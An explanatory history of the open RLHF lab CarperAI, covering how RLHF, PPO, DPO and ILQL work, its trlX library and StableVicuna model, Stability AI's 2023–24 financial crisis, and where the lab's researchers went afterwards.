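# The decline of CarperAI in 2023–24 and where its researchers went

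## What CarperAI was and what it had built by mid-2023

CarperAI was an open research lab that worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers people prefer. Louis Castricato, a researcher at Brown University, started it in 2022 inside EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that worked on the chat platform Discord. The lab soon joined Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its best-known product was trlX, a free software library for RLHF. CarperAI faded between mid-2023 and early 2024. No public notice of its closing is known, so anyone dating the end has to rely on releases, code changes, papers and participants' later accounts.

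### How RLHF works

After pretraining, a language model has learnt only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, because web pages do both. RLHF uses human judgement to correct this. In December 2022, Castricato and Alex Havrilla, who together wrote CarperAI's first software, explained the method with Nathan Lambert and Leandro von Werra in Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*.

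The work usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains on them until it replies in the right form. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, needed only about 10,000 examples for this step.

Next the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators mark which they prefer. These comparisons are more reliable than scores out of ten, which are noisy because people use the scale differently.

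These preference pairs train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and gives out a single number, *r(x, y)*. For each pair, with preferred answer *y_w* and rejected answer *y_l*, the usual loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 in favour of the preferred answer gives about 0.88. The reward model can be far smaller than the language model whose answers it scores. OpenAI paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a language model of 175 billion.

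Only now does reinforcement learning come in. The language model, called the policy and written π, adjusts its parameters to earn high scores while staying near its starting point, π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets its weight. Without this penalty, the policy can drift into gibberish that scores well, because the reward model only approximates human preferences.

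Early RLHF systems mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this step. In each round, the policy generates a batch of answers, known as rollouts, and the reward model scores them. The system subtracts the KL penalty from the scores, and PPO updates the policy while limiting how far any one update can move it. This process is demanding because a typical setup has to run the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and a value function that estimates future reward, while constantly switching between generating text and training on it.

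Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, removes most of that machinery with a piece of algebra. For any reward *r*, the policy that maximises the objective above is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Turn that around and the reward equals β·log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. So the policy itself can stand in for the reward model in the pairwise loss:

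$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer in one pair by 1.5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 0.5, the margin in the square brackets is 2, which β shrinks to 0.2. The model's implied preference for the better answer is σ(0.2), about 0.55, and the loss is −log 0.55, about 0.60. Before training, the margin was 0, the preference 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The loss has fallen only slightly, even though the odds of the good answer against the bad one have grown more than sevenfold. With such a small β, the policy must move far from its starting point before the loss becomes small. A preference of 0.88 would require a margin of 20.

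Castricato later compared PPO and DPO in an early 2024 interview with Lambert, Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*. He said PPO could work very well, but much of the secret was to launch perhaps 300 runs, stop 99 per cent of them, often after three or four gradient steps, and keep the few that looked promising. Hobbyists can't do that, but DPO got them most of the way with a fraction of the computing power. DPO has not made reinforcement learning obsolete. Lambert writes that RL-based methods "continue to win out" despite their cost, and describes the leading training recipes of 2026 as using more reinforcement learning. DPO only caught on in the autumn of 2023, so CarperAI did its main work while most open RLHF still used PPO.

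### From a fork to a lab

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to build a public replica of OpenAI's GPT-3. Its members were volunteers, and Phang, Bradley and colleagues, including Castricato, admitted in *EleutherAI* (2022) that keeping unpaid people committed was hard. By spring 2022, several of its leaders had left for jobs or their own companies. Castricato had finished a project on preference learning at the end of 2021 and saw that nobody in open source was trying to build models like InstructGPT. EleutherAI's retrospective on the period dates the start of CarperAI to the middle of that spring.

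By Castricato's account, he had tried PPO on text in 2021 and got nowhere. The one obvious library, von Werra's TRL, was by then abandoned and full of bugs, so he and Havrilla made a fork, a separate copy they could change freely. They began adding support for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for spreading the training of a large model over many processors. They planned to merge the result back into TRL and had no lab in mind. But a tool that engineers would want to use needed a full rewrite, which they designed around EleutherAI's computing cluster. If it ran there, it could run on other clusters too, and CarperAI formed around that idea. Interconnects quotes Castricato as saying that the lab joined Stability AI "shortly after".

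He gave no date, and the descriptions from late 2022 conflict. Phang and colleagues called CarperAI a lab within EleutherAI. Habib called it a subsidiary of Stability in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. In a shorter retrospective, published around the start of 2023, EleutherAI listed Castricato's group among three that had left to start their own organisations. All three descriptions were probably loosely true, since the people and the Discord culture came from EleutherAI and the money increasingly came from Stability.

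It is hard to say how much money Stability gave CarperAI. Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022), a profile of Stability's founder, described CarperAI as one of the teams that the company funded and worked with. By EleutherAI's count, the lab grew to 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers within about eight months, but it is unclear whether Stability paid all 13. Habib wrote that CarperAI would train its largest planned model on Stability's supercomputer, which Mostaque said cost $5 million a month. Lambert, interviewing Castricato, guessed that the promise of compute had drawn the lab in, which fits the other evidence.

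### The 70-billion-parameter plan

In October 2022, a week after releasing trlX, CarperAI announced that it would build and give away a large language model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic already had such models but had not released their weights. EleutherAI and Multi, a business automation startup, would train the base model. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Humanloop, which made tools for adapting models to feedback, would collect the human judgements. Hugging Face would host the finished model and help with demonstrations and evaluation.

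The announcement promised a "chinchilla-optimal" model without giving its size. Habib said it would have 70 billion parameters and be trained from scratch. The term "chinchilla-optimal" comes from DeepMind's finding, earlier that year, that developers had been training large models on too little text for their size.

EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters and had trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments), which happened to be about the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, the planned 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.4 trillion tokens. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the new model would have taken about twelve times as much computation as GPT-NeoX-20B, before any RLHF. The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* reported that CarperAI was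 still looking for volunteers to work on the model.

Even so, Clark (2022), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 307*, thought CarperAI would probably put "far and away the most capable language model" on the open internet, and for that reason worried about misuse.

There is no sign that the model was ever released. In December 2022 Mercury still described it as in progress. CarperAI's Hugging Face account holds fourteen models. None of the ten most recently updated is larger than 13 billion parameters, and the other four have not changed since that December. The project's fate is not documented. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA models, which gave researchers strong base models of up to 65 billion parameters. This removed much of the reason to train one from scratch, but that is an inference from the timing.

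The account holds three models, of 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, that write changes to existing code, and a dataset of 10.7 million code changes from GitHub. It also holds a small but complete example of RLHF applied to summarising text: a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and a policy after PPO, all posted by mid-January 2023. Besides trlX, the lab had released a second library, OpenELM, for evolutionary search with language models.

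### StableVicuna

CarperAI came closest to its original promise with StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot released on 28 April 2023. Stability AI presented it as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. Duy Phung of CarperAI trained it, starting from Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA 13B that other researchers had tuned to follow instructions.

Phung followed the three training stages of the InstructGPT recipe, but used public datasets instead of the custom human feedback planned in 2022.

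| Stage | Data |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | OpenAssistant: 161,443 human-written messages in 66,497 conversation trees; GPT4All: 437,605 prompts and responses; Alpaca: 52,000 instructions with answers |
| Reward model | OpenAssistant: 7,213 preference samples; Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data: 160,800 labels; Stanford Human Preferences: 348,718 preferences |
| PPO | 128 rollouts per round, four passes over each batch, initial KL coefficient of 0.1 |

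About two thirds of the preference data came from the Stanford set, which covers questions on subjects from cooking to philosophy. Under 2 per cent came from OpenAssistant, the only one of the three datasets also used in the supervised stage. OpenAI's models generated much of the supervised text. The PPO settings come from CarperAI's model card, *StableVicuna-13B*, which differs from Stability's post on a few details. For example, the card lists GPT-4 as the source of the GPT4All responses, while the post lists GPT-3.5 Turbo. The post is almost certainly right, since the GPT4All title cited in the card includes GPT-3.5 Turbo.

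StableVicuna was less open than the label "open source" suggested. CarperAI could not redistribute Meta's weights, so it published only the numerical difference between StableVicuna and LLaMA. Users had to apply to Meta for LLaMA's weights and add the difference to them. Both licences ruled out commercial use. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry, the lab released no training code for the model beyond the script for combining the weights, and no paper or preprint accompanied it. Anyone could inspect trlX itself, but reproducing StableVicuna's training run was harder.

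There is also little evidence about StableVicuna's quality. Stability published a chart of benchmark results against chatbots of similar size, and The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce* rated it on a par with earlier open chatbots. Even if StableVicuna had clearly outperformed Vicuna, that would not have shown that RLHF helped, because StableVicuna had also had an extra round of supervised training. CarperAI had argued in 2022 that RLHF "dramatically reduces" the risks of language models, but according to the model card, the lab had not studied how the fine-tuning affected toxicity.

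Stability promised weeks of further improvement. The commit history of CarperAI's *stable-vicuna-13b-delta* (2023) ends on 19 May, with two small changes to configuration files.

### FreeWilly, and what came after it

On 21 July 2023 Stability released two much larger models, FreeWilly1, built on LLaMA 65B, and FreeWilly2, built on Meta's new Llama 2 70B. Within a week it renamed them Stable Beluga 1 and 2, explaining that belugas are gentler than orcas. Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023) announced them as the work of "Stability AI and its CarperAI lab".

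A 70-billion-parameter model with CarperAI's name attached appeared nine months after the original plan. It differed from the planned model in that Meta had done the pretraining, the licence was non-commercial, and the fine-tuning involved no RLHF. The developers followed Orca, a Microsoft method in which a smaller model learns from the step-by-step explanations of a stronger one. They used supervised training on 600,000 synthetic examples, about a tenth as many as Microsoft had used. On 27 July, Stable Beluga 2 ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models and Stable Beluga 1 ranked fourth.

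It is unclear how much of this was CarperAI's work. VentureBeat's *Stability AI unveils new FreeWilly language models* reported that the subsidiary had released the FreeWilly models, but the files are in Stability's account, and the model card for Stable Beluga 2 lists only Stability AI as the developer.

Stable Beluga 2 appears to be the last new language model credited to the lab. One of the code models was updated in December 2024, but this was probably maintenance, since the two smaller versions date from January 2023. Later, on 20 September 2023, CarperAI updated a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 whose name refers to PickScore, a reward model for images. A week after that, the lab posted experiments with its library *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning X*, which applied reinforcement learning to image generators and had DPO on its roadmap.

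## Stability AI's troubles and the departure of CarperAI's researchers

CarperAI's last releases came out while its funder, Stability AI, was running out of money, and the lab declined over the same months. Stability's troubles may not have caused that decline. Louis Castricato, who led CarperAI, left before the crisis at Stability reached its height, and at least three of the lab's engineers were still working at Stability in early 2024.

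### From a $1 billion valuation to unpaid bills

In the summer of 2022, Stability was a small company that had fallen behind on its payments to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its main supplier of computing power. Its investors had recently valued it at $100 million. In August it unveiled Stable Diffusion, and within about ten days Coatue, a New York hedge fund, wrote to the founder, Emad Mostaque. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair*, reconstructed the deal for Fortune from interviews and company documents. In September, Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a $500 million valuation. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley investment firm, then joined as co-leader, and the round closed on 19 September at $101 million, valuing Stability at $1 billion. Stability paid off AWS and announced the investment on 17 October 2022, the same month CarperAI promised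 its large open model.

By the end of January 2023, the Coatue partner on Stability's board had told the company to hire a new chief executive, according to one of Mathews and Garfinkle's sources. Investors also wanted Mostaque to raise more money. Bloomberg reported a target valuation of about $4 billion. Mostaque disputes that there were formal talks about a valuation, and no large new round followed.

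On 4 June 2023 Forbes published an exposé that accused Mostaque of exaggerating his credentials, Stability's partnerships and what the company could do. One dispute concerned credit for Stable Diffusion. PetaPixel's *'So Many Things Don't Add Up'* (2023) explained that the program began as Latent Diffusion, the work of university researchers in Munich and Heidelberg, and that Stability offered them a supercomputer to develop it. Mostaque denied the allegations in a blog post. Even so, relations with investors cooled almost at once, which was dangerous because Stability depended on their money and its cash was already running low.

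According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*, an internal forecast from October 2023, which Forbes later obtained, showed that Stability expected to spend $153 million that year and take in $11 million. Computing made up $99 million of the spending and staff the other $54 million. The company had less than $4 million in cash, enough for about ten days at that rate of spending.

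The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported, drawing on the same Forbes investigation, that Stability had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay its $7 million August bill at the end of October. It also had AWS bills for September and October, and owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another supplier of computing power.

One proposed remedy was to resell computing power to other companies. Stability told investors that this would bring in $139 million in 2024, about 98 per cent of its projected revenue. The plan could have hurt an in-house research lab by leaving it fewer processors for training models, but there is no sign that CarperAI lost any machines this way.

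### The fight over Mostaque and the rescue

Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October 2023. A source told Mathews and Garfinkle that it did so because of a conflict arising from the chipmaker Intel's new investment in Stability. Lightspeed gave up its board observer seat that autumn, and Bloomberg reported that the reason was differences about the company's direction. On 24 October Coatue wrote to Stability's leadership, calling on Mostaque to resign and the company to negotiate a sale. It could not force either, because Mostaque held a majority of the votes.

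Intel's money did not solve the problem. Forbes later found that the chipmaker had put in $20 million of a reported $50 million.

Mostaque stayed for another five months and resigned on 23 March 2024. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) linked the resignation to quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures. Mostaque told Fortune that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business", and that he had been thinking about leaving for a month. He planned to work on decentralised AI. He declined to discuss the break with Coatue and Lightspeed, except to point out that he still controlled the company.

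He also defended his record, saying that most two-year-old companies were not building leading models for several media at once and that OpenAI had had seven years and over a billion dollars. But he admitted to mistakes in managing the team and said that Stability had only begun to focus on revenue in late 2023. That new focus could well have counted against CarperAI, which gave away most of its known work, but the lab had already lost its leader by then.

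The two interim chief executives, Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte, announced layoffs to staff later still, on 17 April 2024. UKTN (2024), a British technology news site, put the number at around 20, while SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI to lay off 10% of its staff* (2024) gave it as a tenth of the workforce, which implies about 200 employees. An anonymous source told the start-up news site Sifted that the cuts would remove most of the British team. If around 20 people were laid off, that can be right only if Stability had fewer than about 40 people in Britain. The layoffs cannot have started CarperAI's decline, which was well under way by the previous autumn.

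New investors rescued Stability AI on 25 June 2024. The company named Prem Akkaraju, a film technology executive, as chief executive and Sean Parker, the former president of Facebook, as executive chairman (Stability AI, 2024). The new investors included Coatue and Lightspeed, the two firms that had fallen out with Mostaque. Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024) attributed the $80 million figure to a person familiar with the deal.

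Debt relief was worth far more than the new cash. Complete Music Update (2024), citing The Information, reported that cloud providers and other suppliers had agreed to forgive about $100 million that Stability owed and $300 million in future obligations. The company survived, and Stability AI (2026) announced a further $76 million in funding on 25 August 2026, bringing the total under Akkaraju to $232 million.

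### Why Castricato left

In his interview with Interconnects in late February 2024, Castricato said he had left "last summer" to rejoin EleutherAI because he missed being an engineer. He said he loved getting up, writing code, eating a little and going to sleep.

According to the biography in *trlX* (Castricato, 2023), a one-page workshop abstract, he had been Stability's head of large language models as well as CarperAI's team lead. Someone with both jobs would probably have had little time to program, which makes the reason he gave plausible. By December 2023 he was a research scientist at EleutherAI, working on RLHF infrastructure and engineering, which also fits that reason.

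He left at least a month before Coatue's letter, at least six months before Mostaque resigned, and before the layoffs of April 2024, so none of these events can have prompted him to leave.

They don't rule out Stability's earlier troubles. The Forbes exposé appeared at the start of that summer, when cash was already running low, and the first AWS bill that Stability is known to have underpaid was for July. As head of language models, Castricato may have known more about the finances than outsiders did. He gave no month for his departure, so it is unclear whether he decided to leave before or after the exposé.

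Castricato may also have left things out of his explanation, from discretion or obligation. When the conversation turned to Stability, the interviewer, Nathan Lambert, offered to fill in some of the history himself "so you don't have to say anything". Lambert added that non-disclosure agreements covered CarperAI's private work for industry. By the time of the interview, Castricato had co-founded SynthLabs with Nathan Lile, Stability's former chief of staff. Founding a company seems at odds with his wish to return to full-time programming, although he may have been sincere about it the summer before.

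Other people left Stability for reasons largely unrelated to its finances. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran its work on audio models, left in 2023 because he objected to its position on copyright. Sifted counted more than ten senior departures in the year to April 2024. Castricato left during the same period, but we cannot infer a shared cause without knowing each person's reasons.

### Where the other researchers went

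For most of the others, the best evidence is the affiliations on their papers, which can be badly out of date. The main *trlX* paper (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) appeared at a conference in December 2023 and still listed Castricato at CarperAI, months after he had left. His workshop abstract came out the same week and listed him at EleutherAI. Researchers often give the institution where they did the work, and conference papers take months to reach print, so a CarperAI affiliation on a December paper does not show that the lab was still active then.

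The table lists the next known affiliation of each main trlX contributor. For those who stayed at Stability, the date is that of the latest paper that lists Stability as their affiliation.

| Name | Role at CarperAI | Next known affiliation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | | | |
| Louis Castricato | Founder and team lead | EleutherAI, research scientist | Summer 2023 |
| Alex Havrilla | Co-wrote the first software; lead author of the trlX paper | Meta, as an intern, while at Georgia Tech | By March 2024 |
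| Aman Tiwari | trlX contributor | Independent researcher | By December 2023 |
| **Stayed at Stability AI** | | | |
| Maksym Zhuravinskyi | trlX contributor | Stability's language team | March 2024 |
| Duy Phung | trlX contributor; trained StableVicuna | Stability's language team | February 2024 |
| Jonathan Tow | trlX contributor | Stability's language team | February 2024 |
| **Not established** | | | |
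| Shahbuland Matiana | trlX contributor | Not established | Not established |
| Members who worked on code models and open-ended learning | Code models; OpenELM | Not established | Not established |

Of the seven people credited in the June 2023 software citation for *trlX* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2023), only Matiana did not also sign the December paper. That alone does not show when Matiana left, since software credits and paper authorship follow different rules.

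CarperAI had 13 full-time staff at one point, by EleutherAI's count. Even if all seven named people were among them, six others remain unaccounted for, along with dozens of volunteers.

On the December paper, Zhuravinskyi, Phung and Tow each listed both Stability and CarperAI as affiliations, and all three stayed at Stability. Havrilla's second affiliation was Georgia Tech, and Tiwari was listed as an independent researcher who had done the work while at CarperAI; neither listed Stability. The people with a formal tie to the parent company seem to have stayed there when the lab faded, while those with looser ties moved on, but the group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

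### What they worked on next

Havrilla kept working on reinforcement learning for language models. During his internship at Meta, he led a comparison of training methods for mathematical reasoning, published in March 2024 as *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024). Zhuravinskyi, a co-author, still gave Stability as his affiliation, so at least one collaboration outlasted the lab.

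The experiment compared PPO, trlX's main algorithm, with a much simpler method called expert iteration. For expert iteration, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers discarded wrong answers and duplicates, trained the original model on the rest, and repeated the process until the results stopped improving. They tested both methods on Meta's Llama 2 models, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems whose answers a program can check.

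Expert iteration, the simpler method, did slightly better than PPO. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 48 per cent of the test problems on its first attempt. The best version of PPO raised this to 51 per cent and expert iteration to 53 per cent. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 41, 46 and 48 per cent. PPO also needed about as many samples as expert iteration, although the more sophisticated algorithm might have been expected to need fewer.

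Havrilla and his co-authors suggest that the models explored too little during reinforcement learning. The models rarely found solutions much beyond those the fine-tuned model could already produce, so PPO had little new to learn from. The result comes from small models and maths problems with clear answers, so it doesn't show how PPO compares on human preferences. Still, a co-author of CarperAI's PPO software had found that a simpler alternative could match PPO on an important task.

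The change of method was even clearer at Stability, where Zhuravinskyi, Phung and Tow all worked on Stable LM 2, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow et al., 2024) credits the model to the "Stability AI Language Team". Tow was a co-lead author and one of the report's three contacts.

The team trained the model with DPO on comparisons in the style of human preference data, using the Alignment Handbook, a set of training recipes from Hugging Face. Phung had trained StableVicuna with PPO less than a year earlier. StableVicuna's reward model used more than 500,000 preference samples, while the DPO stage for Stable LM 2 used about 76,000 pairs from two public datasets. The team removed ties, duplicates, and any pair whose preferred answer scored below eight out of ten.

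They also set β to only 0.01, which left the model freer to move away from its starting point, and reported that the low value helped stabilise training and improve the final model. So in early 2024, former CarperAI engineers were still doing preference learning at Stability, but with another organisation's tools and without a reinforcement learning loop.

### Did Stability cut the lab's resources?

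There is no direct evidence that Stability cut CarperAI's funding or computing power. The known financial figures cover the whole company and do not list the lab separately. Castricato did not mention a smaller budget or a shortage of processors when he explained why he left.

His comments on hardware point weakly the other way. The lab typically used about 100 graphics processors (GPUs) for PPO on models of 70 billion parameters or more. It also gained access to TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, "towards the end". He told Interconnects that EleutherAI still had some GPUs from Stability in February 2024, though it also had other suppliers. So Stability had not cut off all outside researchers, even after it began leaving its own bills unpaid.

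Bellagente and colleagues trained Stable LM 2 on 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs rented from Amazon, which Stability was struggling to pay. The training took about 92,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on the full cluster. At ordinary cloud prices it would have cost about $322,000, or 0.3% of a $99 million computing budget. Stability could evidently still find machines for a small language model, but that is little evidence of whether it would have paid for the much larger experiments CarperAI had wanted to run.

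It remains quite possible that Stability cut its support for CarperAI. With ten days' cash, the company had strong reason to save money, and a lab that gave away its software would have been easy to cut. Stability could also have ended CarperAI without reducing anyone's computing power, by moving its engineers onto Stability-branded models. The careers of Zhuravinskyi, Phung and Tow fit that explanation best, but they had already listed Stability as an employer or affiliation alongside CarperAI, so even for them it is hard to say when one job ended and the other began.

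## How development of trlX stopped

CarperAI released the last version of trlX, its RLHF library, in June 2023, and the last recorded change to the code is from 8 January 2024. By then the library could do much of what the lab built it to do. But the lab never fully solved the hardest part, running PPO on models with 70 billion parameters or more, and most people with modest hardware were switching to DPO, which trlX did not offer.

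### What trlX did

trlX took a language model and a source of rewards, and trained the model to earn more of them. The source could be a function that the user wrote. One example in CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the library's README file, trains the small model GPT-2 with a function that counts how often the word "cats" appears. In ordinary RLHF, the function would call a reward model instead. Users could also supply a fixed set of texts, each with a reward attached.

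PPO needs the function, because the model keeps writing new text that something has to score. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), the other main algorithm in trlX, learns from the fixed set and generates nothing during training. It adds a small network to the language model, which estimates *Q(s, a)*: the total reward to expect if the model, having written the text *s*, adds the token *a* and then continues well. At generation time these estimates shift the model's ordinary probabilities, π₀:

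$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,Q(s,a)\big)$$

The constant α sets how much weight the estimates get. With α = 1, if two tokens start out equally likely, the one whose *Q* value is higher by 1 becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

The library had two sets of trainers. For models of up to 20 billion parameters it used Accelerate, Hugging Face's software for training on several GPUs. For larger models it used Nvidia's NeMo, which can split a single layer across GPUs, place different layers on different GPUs, and divide a long text between them. *CarperAI/trlx* (von Werra, Tow and colleagues, 2023) dates the first NeMo trainer, which ran only ILQL, to version 0.5.0, on 22 February 2023. PPO on NeMo was the trainer closest to the lab's original ambition. It arrived in version 0.7.0, the library's final release, according to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms,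 a service that indexes open-source projects.

### What the trlX paper found

In their December 2023 paper, Havrilla and colleagues tested the library on two tasks. For the first, they fine-tuned models of up to 20 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, trained a reward model on 92,534 samples of human preference data, and ran PPO against it. They trained the ILQL models without a reward model, counting each preferred summary as +1 and each rejected one as −1. Annotators compared the results with summaries from models of the same size that had received only supervised fine-tuning. At 6 and 20 billion parameters, they chose PPO's summaries more than 70 per cent of the time. ILQL did slightly worse but used a fraction of the computation.

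The second task used Anthropic's data on helpful conversation. Both PPO and ILQL beat the supervised models at least 60 per cent of the time. For ILQL, crude +1 and −1 labels worked better than the reward model's scores. The best reward model picked the answer that people had preferred in only 72 per cent of test pairs, so its scores would have put many pairs in the wrong order.

The paper also bears on the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that sometimes follows RLHF. Averaging the six benchmark scores reported for the 20-billion-parameter model gives these figures:

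| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 48% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 38% |
| PPO alone | 47% |
| ILQL | 48% |

Havrilla and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop. The numbers fit that conclusion, although two of the six tests account for about two thirds of the drop, and better supervised data might have done less harm. PPO worked without supervised fine-tuning only for the 6- and 20-billion-parameter models, because the smaller ones could not reach high rewards that way.

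trlX was nearly as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, a rival library from Microsoft. With a 6.7-billion-parameter model, trlX processed 0.41 samples per second on each GPU and DeepSpeed-Chat processed 0.44. With a 66-billion-parameter model, trlX processed 0.043 and DeepSpeed-Chat 0.076, but that comparison is unfair to trlX because it was training half the model's parameters, while DeepSpeed-Chat trained only small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters.

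The paper's main claim was that trlX could train models "up to and exceeding 70 billion parameters". Its quality tests only went up to 20 billion, so they show that trlX worked well at medium scale but not how well it worked at the largest scale.

### PPO at 70 to 100 billion parameters

The best account of the largest runs is Castricato's 2024 interview with Interconnects. He said that most of CarperAI's problems with trlX came from scaling PPO to models far larger than 20 billion parameters. The lab tested mainly on Nvidia models of about 100 billion parameters, and each run used about 100 GPUs across 10 to 12 machines.

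One difficulty was the value function, which predicts future reward. PPO makes actions more likely when they do better than predicted and less likely when they do worse, so if the predictions start out as noise, the first updates push the policy in arbitrary directions. CarperAI dealt with this by training the value function alone before updating the policy.

Early stopping was another workaround. Castricato thought that quickly stopping failed runs was the main difference between a good PPO library and a bad one. Havrilla and colleagues stopped runs early to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They also needed batches of at least 128 samples to keep training stable. None of this is conceptually hard, but it takes many runs to get right, and each run at this scale occupied a cluster.

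Castricato did not think CarperAI ever found a very effective way to copy updated weights from the training software to the server that generated rollouts, and he believed Nvidia's own RLHF library hadn't either. At this scale, trlX used different software for training and generation, and the two split the model across GPUs differently. After an update, the system had to send the new weights over the network and fit them into the server while it was running. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model come to 200 GB. Standard tools for speeding up generation didn't help much, because they work poorly with a model whose weights keep changing.

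The CPUs that coordinated the GPUs were also a bottleneck. Castricato recalled that coordination took up "like 80 percent" of the processing time. If the figure is right, eliminating this overhead would have made training five times as fast, while faster GPUs could have saved at most a fifth of the time. The team considered replacing the Python code between generation and training with a faster language such as Rust. There is no sign that it did, and trlX remained a Python library.

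These are one person's recollections from at least half a year later, and the 80 per cent figure is plainly rough. But the paper supports them, since even in its experiments generating rollouts could take ten times as long as the learning step.

### How much memory DPO saved

Memory use helps explain the move from PPO to DPO. A 20-billion-parameter model takes up 40 GB at two bytes per parameter. The table counts only weights and assumes that all the separate models are the same size.

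| Method | What has to be in memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, nothing shared | Policy, reference model, reward model, value function | 160 GB |
| PPO with trlX's shared layers | Policy, copy of its top 8 layers, reward model | About 87 GB |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | 80 GB |
| DPO with precomputed reference scores | Policy | 40 GB |

Precomputing works because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers and its reference model never changes. A developer can run the reference model over the data once, save the probabilities and unload the model. PPO generates new answers during training, so it needs the reference model available throughout.

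trlX narrowed the gap with what its developers called the Hydra architecture. They froze the lower layers of the model, so that the policy, the reference model and the value function could all share them, and kept a second copy only of the upper layers, which training would change. The estimate of 87 GB assumes eight unfrozen layers, the number Havrilla and colleagues used, out of the 44 in GPT-NeoX-20B, plus a value function that adds almost nothing. That is a saving of about 46 per cent. In their own measurements, on a simple task of writing text with a positive sentiment, the saving reached nearly 50 per cent for the larger models with no loss of reward.

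LoRA adapters saved more, cutting memory use to a third on a 6.9-billion-parameter model while training 0.03 per cent of its parameters. With ILQL on the 20-billion-parameter model, adapters reduced the time to the best reward from 156 minutes on 32 GPUs to 28 minutes on 16, about an eleventh of the GPU time.

Memory alone did not rule out PPO for people with little hardware, because with shared layers its weights took up hardly more memory than those of ordinary DPO. But DPO users can also save memory with adapters, and they don't have to generate rollouts, warm up a value function or copy weights between systems. Castricato said that DPO with precomputed scores took about as much computing power as fine-tuning, which people already did on gaming graphics cards.

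### Did DPO beat ILQL through timing?

ILQL had many of the same advantages as DPO. It needed no rollouts, could do without a reward model, and came close to PPO. Castricato thought it lost to DPO because of "a timing thing." He argued that if ILQL had come out a week after ChatGPT, everyone would have built their tools around it.

The record of trlX is evidence against this. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / CarperAI/trlx issues and pull requests* lists the change that introduced ILQL as number 6, in a repository created on 3 October 2022, so ILQL was almost certainly in trlX before ChatGPT launched at the end of November. When interest in RLHF grew rapidly, ILQL was already available in one of the best-known open libraries for it, months before DPO was published.

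Simplicity is a better explanation, and Castricato partly conceded it, saying that ILQL had some stability problems and was not as simple as DPO. DPO produces an ordinary language model that runs in any standard software, whereas an ILQL model needs its extra network and special code to generate text. Havrilla and colleagues had to write that code separately for each of trlX's two sets of trainers. The release notes for versions 0.6.0 and 0.7.0 list several fixes to ILQL, including one for how it handled truncated texts.

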